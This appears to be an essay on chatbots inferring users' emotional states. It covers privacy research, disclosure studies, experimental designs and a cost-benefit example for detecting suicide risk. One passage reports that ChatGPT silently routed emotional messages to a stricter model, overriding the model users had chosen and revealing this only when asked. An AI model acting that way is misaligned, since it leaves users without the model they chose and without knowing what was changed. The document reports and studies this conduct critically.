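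Anthropic and Google make the detection visible to users. On Claude.ai, a small model scans conversations, including fiction, for signs of suicide or self-harm. When it finds them, Anthropic displays a banner with sources of help. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and the helplines receive nothing from the conversation. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that assesses technology for families, found that Claude tends to consider earlier signs of distress later in the same session. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a similar panel in Google's Gemini. If Gemini recognises a potential crisis, the option to contact a helpline stays available for the rest of the conversation.

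A banner can be wrong or unwelcome, but it shows the user roughly what the system has inferred. If only the chatbot's tone changes, she has to guess what the system inferred.

### Complaints about emotional routing

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) describes a plan to send some conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different model. Reasoning models take longer to answer, and they followed safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests.

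The routing soon extended beyond acute distress. The Decoder reported that it applied to "sensitive or emotional topics", switched models for single messages, and was apparent only if users asked ChatGPT about it. One user's tests suggested that ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional messages and questions about its own persona to a stricter model.

Many paying subscribers were furious. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and said that adults deserved to choose their own model. Subscribers could not turn the routing off at the time. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases similar complaints. One user said that ChatGPT ignored their choice of model and then lectured them. Another said that safety updates were blocking conversations they had held safely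 for months.

These complaints help show why users minded, but not how many did, because people who liked the new answers or never noticed them had little reason to post. Someone who dislikes the changed answers should be satisfied if she can have the old ones back, but if she dislikes having the chatbot infer her state, she should still object even if the answers never change.

Most of the quoted complaints are about the chatbot's answers or the loss of choice. *Emotional Safety Guardrails Are Destroying Trust*, a post on OpenAI's forum, accepts filters for self-harm but objects to a distant, therapeutic tone in conversations where nobody is distressed. It asks for a warmer mode that users can choose, and says that feeling heard is a basic psychological need. A chatbot can hardly meet that need without recognising how the user feels, so the complaint is that ChatGPT misreads users' feelings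 and responds badly as a result.

It is also hard to tell whether anyone who found ChatGPT colder in October was reacting to the router or to an updated model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October that made ChatGPT's default model better at recognising distress.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined complaints that newer models were colder than GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users. The researchers ran three OpenAI models through 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each, and scored 2,100 replies. They found that the models differed in how they balanced caution against engagement, but not in empathy. Users may therefore have mistaken caution for coldness, although the researchers simulated the conversations and tested only a small version of GPT-5.

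OpenAI also seems to have treated the problem as one of tone. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He promised a new version that could behave more like GPT-4o.

Even so, part of the anger about secrecy may be dislike of having one's mental state inferred. A participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues found visible recommendations less intrusive than a chatbot changing how it talks to someone, and said of the latter, "that's when it gets creepy". Silent routing makes this kind of change. It also gives users a reason to watch their words, since an emotional phrase may switch them away from the model they chose. The user who tested the router was already working out which messages triggered it. It is unknown how many people went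 on to avoid such messages.

### Seeing what a chatbot could conclude

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard for an open language model. As people chatted, it showed them the model's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them change an estimate to see how the answers changed. Participants in a small study generally appreciated the dashboard and felt more in control. But it did not cover mood, and people would probably be more bothered by a correct guess that they are lonely than by a wrong guess about their education.

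Monteiro and colleagues came closer to that situation by using people's own ChatGPT histories. They built a tool that made inferences from the histories of 18 regular users and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Each participant judged about twelve inferences, 215 in all. Participants picked half of these because the inferences stood out to them, and the tool added others it rated most sensitive.

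Participants' comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0 out of 5. Afterwards they reported more interest (4.3 out of 5) than fear (1.7), and one compared the tool to a journal. Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The average may understate how comfortable people would be with a typical inference, since the tool deliberately added sensitive ones. But participants may also have been more comfortable because they could look at the results in private and nobody was going to act on them. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they show what a chatbot could conclude, not what ChatGPT had stored.

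Surprise made a large difference:

| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

When a tool inferred that she might be socially isolated, one woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the tool to make it from her earlier conversations. If surprise causes some of the discomfort, telling people in advance what a system can infer should help. It would probably not remove the discomfort entirely, because people in this study were still much less comfortable with intrusive inferences they had expected than with harmless ones. The numbers are small, and the same people rated surprise and comfort together, so general unease could have affected both ratings.

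Mistaken inferences also made participants uncomfortable. They were uncomfortable with 22 of the about 34 inferences they judged inaccurate, or roughly two-thirds, compared with only 15 of the 166 they judged accurate, or 9 per cent. In one case, the tool had taken a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted into ChatGPT and treated it as a fact about them. In another, it had inferred a habit from a single request, and the participant wanted to be able to reply that it was wrong. This matters for safety notes because users apparently cannot dispute them.

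Some accurate inferences bothered people because the inferences went beyond the reason for the conversation. A participant who mainly used ChatGPT for work did not think it needed to remember "any sort of emotional things". By the same reasoning, Ruth might accept a chatbot that remembers her distress when she came to talk about it, but resent one that infers it from a request to shorten an email.

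Participants' comfort also varied with who would use the inferences and for what purpose. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used them to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used them to target adverts, and 2.34 when other companies' tools used them to act on the user's behalf. Each recipient was paired with a different purpose, so it is unclear from the ratings whether the recipient or the purpose mattered more. Monteiro and colleagues did not ask about employers, insurers or relatives, who have more power over a user than most advertisers do.

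### Saying more to a chatbot that seems to understand

A chatbot that infers its user's feelings can encourage her to reveal more of them. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had perceived empathy in a chatbot. Most did not believe it could share their feelings or really care about them, but almost all said they told it more when it seemed empathic. Most took no steps to protect their privacy.

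Much of the appeal was in being understood. One participant said a chatbot had identified the reasons behind their feelings without being told, which made them feel less alone and more willing to open up. Another, who had lost her father, valued that her chatbot remembered what she had said about her grief. Inference and memory were part of what comforted these users, which fits the theory that closeness grows when someone responds with understanding.

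The same abilities could also put people off, even when a chatbot read their mood accurately. A man whose father had died wanted empathy when he asked how to handle grief, but not when he later needed a quick answer in the same chat. Another participant felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then responded to their irritation instead of the problem.

Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had used chatbots for therapy or companionship and had perceived empathy from them. People who find a chatbot's sympathy fake or intrusive may well say less to it, and this study would largely have missed them.

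Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Participants imagined a chatbot with a particular privacy control and rated how it would change their willingness to confide. The ability to delete conversations or accounts was among the most appealing options. Of those asked about deleting single conversations, 46 per cent had already deleted some that were emotionally sensitive.

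Some participants wanted to hide the record from themselves. Fifty gave reasons related to avoiding regret, such as not wanting to come across past feelings again, and one dreaded a "cringe archive". A promise of confidentiality would not relieve this kind of embarrassment, because people can feel it even if nobody else sees the record. A chatbot could cause it by bringing up a user's despair from last month to show that it remembers.

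Participants felt less protected by an option to keep their chats out of AI training than by any other control. Their written answers suggest that the option alerted some of them to a use they had not considered. Kwesi and colleagues conclude that it reduced people's sense of protection, but their statistical analysis shows only that it reassured people less than deletion did, not that they would have felt safer without it. Still, the written answers suggest that telling people about a practice can worry them even when they can refuse it.

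Nearly one in six participants did not think any control would really protect them. If these people keep confiding in chatbots, they may look trusting when they are closer to resigned.

### Why people confide anyway

Many chatbot users tell a machine what they hide from everyone else, unlike monitored workers, who control their faces and voices. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports an extreme case. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who later died by suicide, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If having a machine infer their state made people hold back, one might expect them to tell it less.

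One explanation is that users don't think about what a chatbot could infer or keep. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT. They showed little concern for privacy until a panel began to flag sensitive details in their messages. But everyone used the chatbot without the panel first, so practice could explain part of the change. The sensitive details also came from tasks the researchers had written.

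*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a randomised experiment, gives stronger support. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, some could edit their answers on their own, some could edit them with an AI system that flagged identifying details and suggested replacements, and the rest could not edit. The flags led people to remove 41.2 per cent of the identifying details, while those who edited without them ended up with 2.6 per cent more than they started with.

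People in the three groups reported similar comfort with sharing, so apparently they could reveal more than they would have chosen to, or become more careful, without feeling less comfortable. Part of the effect may come from convenience, since the software offered a ready-made replacement. It also dealt mostly with names, dates and places. Someone who writes to a chatbot about her grief can leave out her employer's name, but she has to mention the grief to discuss it.

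Another possible explanation is that users know the company can draw conclusions about them but trust it to behave well. Monteiro's participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company receiving information about them, and some described this as a bargain they had accepted. A few of Cao's participants assumed that an empathic chatbot would protect their data better. This trust depends on the recipients staying the same, but Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has already introduced adverts based on the context of conversations.

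Users may also be truly comfortable with a chatbot because they find it less judgemental than a person. One of Cao's participants could say personal things to ChatGPT without embarrassment because it had no real empathy. Such users should remain comfortable after learning that the software draws conclusions about them, but perhaps not after learning that a human reviewer may read those conclusions.

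Finally, most experiments are too short for a chatbot to misread people or bring up something they regret, and people may confide freely until that happens. Short experiments can't be the whole explanation, because many participants in the interviews and surveys had used chatbots regularly and still confided in them. But Kwesi and colleagues included only people who used a chatbot for support every month, so their sample left out anyone who had stopped after a bad experience.

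If chatbots began to show users what they had inferred, these explanations would lead to different results:

| Why people confide | What should happen if the modelling became visible |
|---|---|
| They are unaware of it | They share less at once, especially details they don't need to give |
| They trust the company | Little changes until a new recipient appears |
| They feel comfortable with a machine | They share as much as before, or more if they feel understood |
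| Studies have been too short | Little changes at first, but people hold back after a bad experience |

Unawareness probably explains much of why people share names and places, since they removed so many of them after a prompt. It explains less of why they share feelings. Monteiro's participants were mostly curious when they saw what a tool could infer, and Cao's participants liked it when a chatbot recognised something they had not said. But Monteiro and colleagues did not track their participants' later use of ChatGPT, so it is unknown whether they wrote differently afterwards.

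People can also confide in a chatbot and still dislike it inferring their state. One of Monteiro's participants was willing to overlook being "a little creeped out" if the inferences saved her time, and someone with nobody else to talk to may accept far more discomfort. How much people disclose is therefore a poor measure of how much discomfort it causes them. It also leaves out what they decided not to send, such as the sentence Ruth typed on Saturday and deleted.

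## How to measure the effects of being observed

Suppose a company adds mood modelling to a wellbeing chatbot and tells its users. A month later, the system's average estimate of their distress has fallen from 50 to 44. The users may feel better, or they may have stopped mentioning what troubles them. A study therefore can't use this estimate as its outcome measure, because observation may have changed what people show the system, and users who had only stopped talking about their distress would be counted as improved.

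The score also can't be used to compare users with and without modelling, because those without it have no score. Users who see their score may come to feel the state it indicates. The score may also be an inaccurate measure of feelings. Android Authority's *Study finds your smartwatch might be way off* (2025) reports on research that followed 800 Garmin users for three months and found "basically zero" correlation between the watch's stress score and the stress they reported.

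In a better study, researchers would ask people how they feel before any score appears, and would keep the answers from the assistant and its provider. They would also look for changes in behaviour, because people can be guarded with researchers too.

### Four causes, assigned at random

If chance decides whom the assistant models, harsh employers can't distort the comparison as they do in workplace surveys. But being modelled combines several possible causes. The software runs, the user knows about it, she may see the result, and she may know who else receives it. A study can vary each of these separately, which gives 16 combinations. Six are impossible, because nobody can see her score or learn who receives it without also learning that the system models her. The other ten allow these comparisons:

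| What varies | What stays the same | What a difference would show | Ethical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling on or off | Nobody knows about it | Effects on unaware users | Some users have not agreed to it |
| User told or not | Modelling on | Effect of knowing | The untold users have not agreed to it |
| User told or not | Modelling off | Effect of belief alone | Researchers deceive the told users |
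| Result shown or hidden | Modelling on, user told | Effect of seeing a score | A wrong score may upset or falsely reassure |
| Recipient named or not | Modelling on, user told | Effect of knowing who sees the result | A powerful recipient could misuse it |

Researchers can avoid covert modelling and deception if the assistant stores its estimates without using them. The modelling then cannot affect users who don't know about it, so any difference between people who aren't modelled and people who know they are should come from the knowledge. The study needs five groups, none of them deceived. One has no modelling, and the other four are told they are being modelled, with or without a score and with or without a named recipient. A later study could also vary whether the assistant adapts its replies.

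If researchers don't say who will see the result, a nervous user may imagine that her employer will, so naming a counsellor could calm her. Researchers could test evaluation apprehension more cleanly by telling some users that only they will see the result and others that a counsellor will see it too. But a counsellor can't cut anyone's pay, so this study would probably underestimate the dread that Ruth feels about her team leader.

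The assistant should keep checking for signs of suicide risk in every group, including the one without mood modelling, and the researchers should tell all participants about these checks. The study would then measure only the effect of adding mood modelling to crisis detection, not the full effect of being observed.

### Sham monitoring and hidden measurement

In sham monitoring, participants believe that a system is modelling them when it is not. Schlund and Zitek used this method with an invented AI monitor. It is most useful when researchers can't run the real software without changing the assistant's replies. It suits short studies better than long ones, because users may notice after a few weeks that nothing they write makes any difference. Displaying invented scores makes a sham riskier, because someone who is ill could see a good score and decide she doesn't need help.

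Researchers can also measure people without their full knowledge. Ordinary pedometers make people walk more, but French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, cite evidence that people did not walk more when they wore sealed pedometers described to them as "posture monitors". French and colleagues accept such concealment only if the research has strong scientific merit, the protocol justifies the concealment to an ethics committee, and the researchers have a plan for dealing with harm. Researchers should also withhold as little information as possible, for as short a time as possible.

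A milder option is to ask participants to agree in advance that the researchers will hold back one detail until the end. But people who join a study of a wellbeing assistant may well guess that the detail concerns monitoring, which would make the supposedly unaware group suspicious.

Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, avoided the need for a separate unaware group. They sent 827 Swiss internet users a prompt every three days for six weeks and told them the study was about online news. Each time, they randomly chose whether the notification and article concerned the tracking of people's data. For example, one article on American abortion bans had a counterpart about women who deleted period-tracking apps because they feared how others might use the data. After the tracking version, people's comfort with sharing an opinion on the topic was 0.17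 points lower on a five-point scale.

This design is efficient because it compares each person with herself. However, the participants' sense of being watched rose by only 0.04 points, so the articles may have worked partly in another way, such as by describing a specific danger. Also, someone who learns that an assistant models her mood will still know it the next day, so later days can't show how she would behave without that knowledge. A study of modelling could instead tell everyone at the start and then show a reminder on randomly chosen days. That would measure the effect of thinking about the modelling, but not the effect of a record that grows over months.

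### When the questionnaire is part of the problem

The MERIT guidance ("MEasurement Reactions In Trials"), by French and colleagues, makes 14 recommendations to researchers who run health trials. It describes six ways measurement can bias a trial, all of which could affect this trial. If only the modelled users answer daily questions about their mood, the questions may cause any difference between the groups. If everyone answers them, the comparison group experiences much of what the assistant does to its users, which makes the assistant's effect look smaller. The questions may also make people more receptive to the assistant, or raise everyone's anxiety so much that it can rise little further. Staff who see a worrying answer may give that person extra attention. People who tire of the questions may drop out, perhaps more from one group than from another.

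The guidance therefore recommends asking all groups the same questions at the same times, and asking as few as possible. A random subset of participants can answer the more detailed questions. Existing data, such as sick leave records, may make some questions unnecessary.

A Solomon four-group design can show how much the questions matter. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, describe its four arms: people who receive the treatment with or without an assessment at the start, and people who do not receive it, again with or without the assessment. Suppose that everyone rates their anxiety from 0 to 100 at the end of the trial, with these invented averages:

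| | Told of modelling | No modelling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety questionnaire at the start | 47 | 44 | 3 |
| No questionnaire at the start | 46 | 41 | 5 |

A conventional trial would include only the first row and conclude that modelling raises anxiety by 3 points. For ordinary users, who don't fill in research questionnaires, the increase is 5 points. The trial underestimates the increase because the questionnaire makes the comparison group more anxious. This is plausible, since in randomised studies cited by French and colleagues, people who answered questions about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who had not.

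French and colleagues recommend the full design only when several features of a trial suggest a serious problem. A study of a wellbeing assistant has many of these features, since its main outcome is anxiety, participants repeatedly report it themselves, and some see their scores at once. But comparing the 3 with the 5 reliably requires a very large sample. A simpler solution is to skip the opening questionnaire and randomise so many people that the groups are almost certain to start out alike. A company with millions of users could easily do this.

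### Starting, stopping and talking to colleagues

*Momentary Stressor Logging and Reflective Visualizations* (2024) shows why start dates matter. For 100 days, a smartwatch app prompted 122 people when their bodies showed signs of stress, asked whether they were stressed and why, and gave them weekly charts. Their reported stress fell over 14 weeks. They may have learned what caused their stress, since they described changes they had made to their daily lives. But they all received the prompts, so reported stress could also have fallen because they got bored with the questions or because first reports tend to be too high.

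A study could randomly assign users to start being modelled in either the first week or the eighth, and ask everyone the same questions throughout. The late starters would serve as a control group for the first seven weeks. If they know they will be modelled later, though, they may worry in advance, which would hide part of the effect.

Researchers can test whether people get used to being modelled by comparing modelled users with the unmodelled group after one week, one month and three months. A withdrawal phase can then test whether the effects outlast the modelling. After three months, researchers randomly assign modelled users to keep or lose the modelling and tell them which. If those who lose it become less anxious but still avoid certain topics, their avoidance has become a habit that no longer depends on fear.

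*The observer in the Pocket* (Allmeta, 2026), a dissertation on diet tracking, states that reactions to measurement usually disappear after a day or two. Researchers who want to know what people normally eat can reasonably discard those days, but in a study of observation, those reactions are part of the result. It is better to start the questionnaires a week before the modelling, so that people get used to the questions first.

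Participants may also talk to one another. If a colleague in the group without modelling learns that the assistant estimates Ruth's mood, the colleague may start to watch her own words. Researchers can prevent much of this by assigning whole teams or households to the same group. This requires more participants, because colleagues resemble one another, so each adds less information. If teams have ten members and 5 per cent of the variation in anxiety lies between teams, the study needs 45 per cent more participants than one that assigns people individually.

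### What to measure

Established questionnaires cover anxiety and rumination well. The GAD-7 measures how often seven symptoms of anxiety have bothered someone over the past two weeks, and the state form of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory measures how she feels right now. The Ruminative Responses Scale has separate items for brooding and reflection. The Emotion Regulation Questionnaire has four items on expressive suppression, or hiding feelings, but they cover a person's general habits, not how she behaves towards software.

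*The validation of the Perceived Surveillance Scale* (Segijn, Opree and van Ooijen, 2022) tests a four-item measure of how much people feel that companies are watching their every move, checking up on them, looking over their shoulder and entering their private space. The scale gave consistent results in samples of 137, 1,008 and 527 Americans, but all three studies concerned personalised advertising. By design, it measures whether people feel watched but not whether they mind.

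Researchers have adapted the scale for other observers. *Slovenski prevod lestvic zaznanega nadzorovanja*, by Bartol, Fatur and Petrovčič, provides a Slovenian version for surveillance by peers. Versions for an employer or a chatbot should be possible, though each would need its own validation. They would also need new items, because none of the four existing items covers a system's ability to work out what someone feels.

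The scale may distinguish between people better than it tracks changes in one person. Festic and colleagues used a version of it 19 times and found a reliability of 0.99 for differences between participants, but only 0.66 for changes within the same participant. The questions could also make people in the comparison group feel watched for the first time, so researchers should put the questions last or give them to only some participants. *Being observed in the digital era* (Lefkeli, Tulan and Gürhan‐Canli, 2022) offers an alternative that covers observation by companies, governments and other people.

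*Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) presents a newer questionnaire, tested on 415 people, that measures what people stop doing. It has 16 items for surveillance by companies, or 8 in a short form. It was designed for situations such as personalised advertising, so it may miss what people leave out when they confide in a chatbot. Researchers should also keep questions about different activities separate. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) surveyed 898 Swiss internet users and found different patterns for searching, giving opinions and disclosing personal information.

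| Possible cost | What to use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | GAD-7; State-Trait Anxiety Inventory | Items on fear of what a system might conclude |
| Rumination | Brooding items of the Ruminative Responses Scale | Whether a score set it off |
| Feeling watched | Perceived Surveillance Scale | A validated version for inferred feelings |
| Hiding feelings | Suppression items of the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire | A validated version for behaviour towards software |
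| Guarded conversation | Topics dropped, disclosures withheld, vaguer language | Any standard, validated measure |

The effect in the last row matters most for a chatbot and is the hardest to measure. Finding out which topics people have dropped requires analysing their messages, which is another form of observation. Researchers could wait until the study ends and then ask permission to analyse the saved chats. The people who refuse may be the most guarded, so researchers could also compare the number of refusals in each group.

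Researchers cannot see what people decided not to send unless they record deleted drafts, which would be more intrusive than most of what they are studying. A list experiment avoids this. Half the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The others do the same with those four plus a fifth, "I kept something important from the assistant this month". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, researchers can estimate that about 30 per cent of people held something back, without asking anyone to admit it directly.

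Guarded users might write shorter messages, use fewer emotion words or say "I" less often, but busy users write short messages too. Researchers should therefore test these signs before relying on them. They could ask volunteers to describe the same bad day twice, once in a private note and once to the assistant, and check whether the software detects the same differences as human readers.

### How many people

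A study has 80 per cent power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 15.7 / d², where d is the effect size in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

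Allmeta reports that reviews of how measurement affects health behaviour found effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.28. The effects of mental-state modelling may be larger, but nobody knows. The last column of the table is based on an assumed dropout rate of 28 per cent, as in the studies of mood monitoring.

| Effect size (d) | People needed per group | People to recruit per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 200 | 278 |
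| 0.2 | 392 | 545 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 2,178 |
| 0.06 | 4,356 | 6,050 |

Most experiments in this field were too small to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, Festic and colleagues' effect on opinion sharing was about 0.13 standard deviations. A comparison of separate groups would have needed more than 900 people per group to detect it, but the researchers detected it with 827 people in total by randomising participants repeatedly.

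Researchers can use the same four modelled groups to test the effect of seeing a score and the effect of having a named recipient. With 196 people in each group, each test compares 392 people with the other 392, so 784 people are enough to test both factors for an effect of 0.2. Testing whether a score is more upsetting when someone else sees it too would take four times as many people, or 3,136, if that difference were also 0.2.

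Large groups are equally important for showing that modelling is safe. If two groups of 392 people have the same average anxiety, the result is still compatible with a harm of up to 0.14 standard deviations. With 1,568 people in each group, the limit falls to 0.07. Unless a threshold for harm is set in advance, as in the planned twelve-week trial of mood ratings, a company could run a small study, find no significant effect and claim that its product is harmless.

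### The minority behind an average

Suppose that modelling raises anxiety by 0.9 standard deviations in a tenth of users and lowers it by 0.1 in everyone else. The average change is zero, however many people take part. Festic and colleagues found that people's reactions varied a good deal, with estimated effects on comfort ranging from about −0.50 to +0.17. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one person in six reacted at least twice as badly as the average, and about one in six became more comfortable.

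Researchers can plan for this by naming the groups most at risk before the study begins. French and colleagues mention a method called "dark logic", in which researchers set out how a well-meant intervention might do harm. For a wellbeing assistant, they might name people who are already anxious, people who tend to brood, and workers who don't trust their managers. If such a group makes up a tenth of users, a random sample of 392 will include about 39 of its members. Detecting a large effect of 0.5 among them takes 63 people in each comparison group, so researchers should recruit extra people from the at-risk group.

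Researchers should also count how many people get much worse, for instance by five points on the GAD-7, the width of one of its severity bands. Some people will get worse without modelling, so this count should be compared with the count in a group that isn't modelled. To distinguish 12 per cent from 8 per cent, a study needs about 880 people in each group. That difference is only the net increase. Modelling might have harmed 4 per cent of users, or harmed 10 per cent and protected 6 per cent who would otherwise have got worse. Switching reminders on and off for the same people would help to show which happened.

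### What a company could learn from its own rollout

Companies often release a feature to some users before others. If they randomize the order, they can use the release as a study with staggered start dates and very large groups, for little more than the cost of a questionnaire.

A company that already models its users can also test the effect of disclosure without deceiving anyone further. It could show a clear notice to a random half of its users now and to the rest a month later. Outside researchers could run a similar test without the company's help by recruiting users of an existing chatbot and explaining its modelling to half of them first.

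A company can easily count how often people delete chats, switch off memory or leave, but it can't tell from these records why they did so. In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of AI systems should examine how an interaction affects the user. They suggest having AI models and human experts rate conversations, and using validated questionnaires to track users over time after a product's release. Ratings of conversations would miss most effects of being observed, because a transcript doesn't contain what the user decided not to write. The questionnaires could detect more of these effects, provided they also reach people who have left.

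Suppose 200 of 1,000 users who learn about the modelling become anxious, compared with 150 of 1,000 who don't know about it. If 80 of the anxious users in the first group then leave, 13 per cent of those who remain in that group will be anxious, compared with 15 per cent of the other group. A company that surveyed only its remaining users could accurately report that those who knew about the modelling were less anxious, even though anxiety was more common in that group before the 80 left.

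Outsiders can detect this only if the company publishes how many people it assigned to each group, how many left and how many answered the questionnaire. It should also publish the exact wording of the notice, what the software still inferred about the group without modelling, and the results for every outcome and every group it named in advance. The company should register the plan publicly before the rollout, as Festic and colleagues did for their experiment, so that it can't choose its favourite outcome afterwards. It shouldn't publish private chats, but it could let independent researchers repeat the analysis on its own secure computers.

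## How to weigh the benefits of inference against the costs of observation

A study like the one just described would measure the harm mental-state modelling does to people, but developers and regulators also need to know its benefits. The modelling can help only if the system is right about people's feelings often enough and someone then does something useful with the result.

### How accurately systems infer feelings

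Researchers have long doubted that software can read emotions from faces. Much of this software relies on the theory that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, and a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found fundamental weaknesses in that theory. Barrett has said that companies "can detect a scowl, but that's not the same thing as detecting anger" (quoted in Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024, *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*).

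Later figures support her. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies that found an average correlation of only 0.31 between emotions and the faces that are supposed to express them. People who felt an emotion made the expected face about 22 per cent of the time. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, face-reading software mistook serious faces for negative feelings, and a language model that analysed people's words came closer than the software to what they said they felt.

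Language models can misread words too. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) tested 14 language models on texts in which people described their own feelings. The emotion words were hidden, and the models' attempts to fill them in often didn't match the originals. The test is hard because several words may suit the same story, and a human reader might also guess wrong. In research cited by Krzemińska and colleagues, language models averaged 81 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 per cent for people. But those tests have answer keys, whereas there is no key for checking a model's reading of a message that someone types on a bad evening.

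Krzemińska and colleagues tested how consistently three models scored the same call-centre conversations over four runs. A reliability of 1 means that all the variation in the scores comes from differences between the conversations, and 0 means that it all comes from rerunning the model. Average reliability for measures of emotion was 0.50 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.78 for GPT-4o audio. The newer Gemini model was much more consistent than the older one at measuring engagement, but not emotion. A consistent score can still be wrong, since a model that always mistook a regional accent for irritation would still score as reliable.

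These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are far more capable and are probably better at inferring feelings from text. They may have improved less at reading faces, because no model can detect a feeling that a face doesn't show.

Companies publish more about how their chatbots respond to suicide risk than about how many people at risk their systems detect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated model followed the company's guidelines in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent. That figure doesn't measure how many people at risk the system misses. In a footnote, the company acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of dangerous conversations.

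### Whether acting on the inference helps

Digital psychological support helps people on average. *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises* cites meta-analyses that found small effects on anxiety and depression for apps, and a moderate effect on depression for digital treatment in general. But an app can offer exercises without inferring anything about its user. To find out whether inference adds to the benefit, researchers have to compare support that responds to a person's state with similar support that doesn't.

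*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier four-week workplace study. People completed more exercises when sensor data triggered the prompts than when the prompts followed a schedule, but their stress did not fall significantly more.

Shimgekar and colleagues then tested their own chatbot with 60 adults for four weeks. It remembered every participant's earlier conversations, and for half the participants it also used data from a ring that tracked sleep, heart rate and activity. Perceived stress fell by 14.2 per cent in the group with rings and by 3.6 per cent in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had also joined a group by answering one of two flyers, only one of which offered a smart ring, so people who liked such devices probably ended up in the ring group. Among those with rings, 44.4 per cent praised the chatbot's personalisation,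 compared with 14.3 per cent of the others. People may therefore value being modelled more than they benefit from it.

A system can also offer support at the right moment without inferring anything from sensors or messages. In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025) worked with 25 people waiting for psychotherapy, who regularly answered questions about how they were doing. Some answers triggered a prompt to seek support from people they knew. They received 377 prompts in 18 days. The study is too small to show how much the prompts helped, but people who get one know what they said to trigger it.

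The most important evidence would come from a trial testing whether a chatbot that tracks distress across conversations prevents suicide attempts, but no such trial seems to have been published. It would need a huge number of participants, because attempts are rare in any given month even among people who talk about suicide.

### A million users in one week

A worked example can show when modelling would be worthwhile. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, though it called this an initial estimate that may change. If the share has held, that is about 1.35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

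The other figures in the example are invented. Suppose a system monitors a million users for a week, and 1,500 of them (0.15 per cent) are at risk. It flags 90 per cent of those at risk (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
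| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12 per cent of the flags are correct, although the system is very accurate by most standards. Very few people are at risk, so even a 1 per cent error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose also that finding someone at risk does 100 times as much good as a wrong flag does harm. If one wrong flag does one unit of harm, the system does 135,000 units of good and 9,985 units of harm, a net benefit of 125,015 units, or 0.125 per user. Modelling is worthwhile only if being observed harms the average user less than this. If one user in eight found a week of being modelled as unpleasant as a wrong flag, and nobody else minded, that harm would cancel the net benefit.

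The general formula for the highest acceptable cost per user is:

**p × s × (1 − h) × B − (1 − p) × (1 − t) × F**

Here p is the share of users at risk, s the sensitivity, t the specificity, B the benefit of finding someone, F the harm of a wrong flag, and h the share of those at risk who hide their state because they know about the modelling. The example sets h to zero, but if a fifth of those at risk begin to hide, the system finds 1,080 people instead of 1,350 and the limit falls to 0.098.

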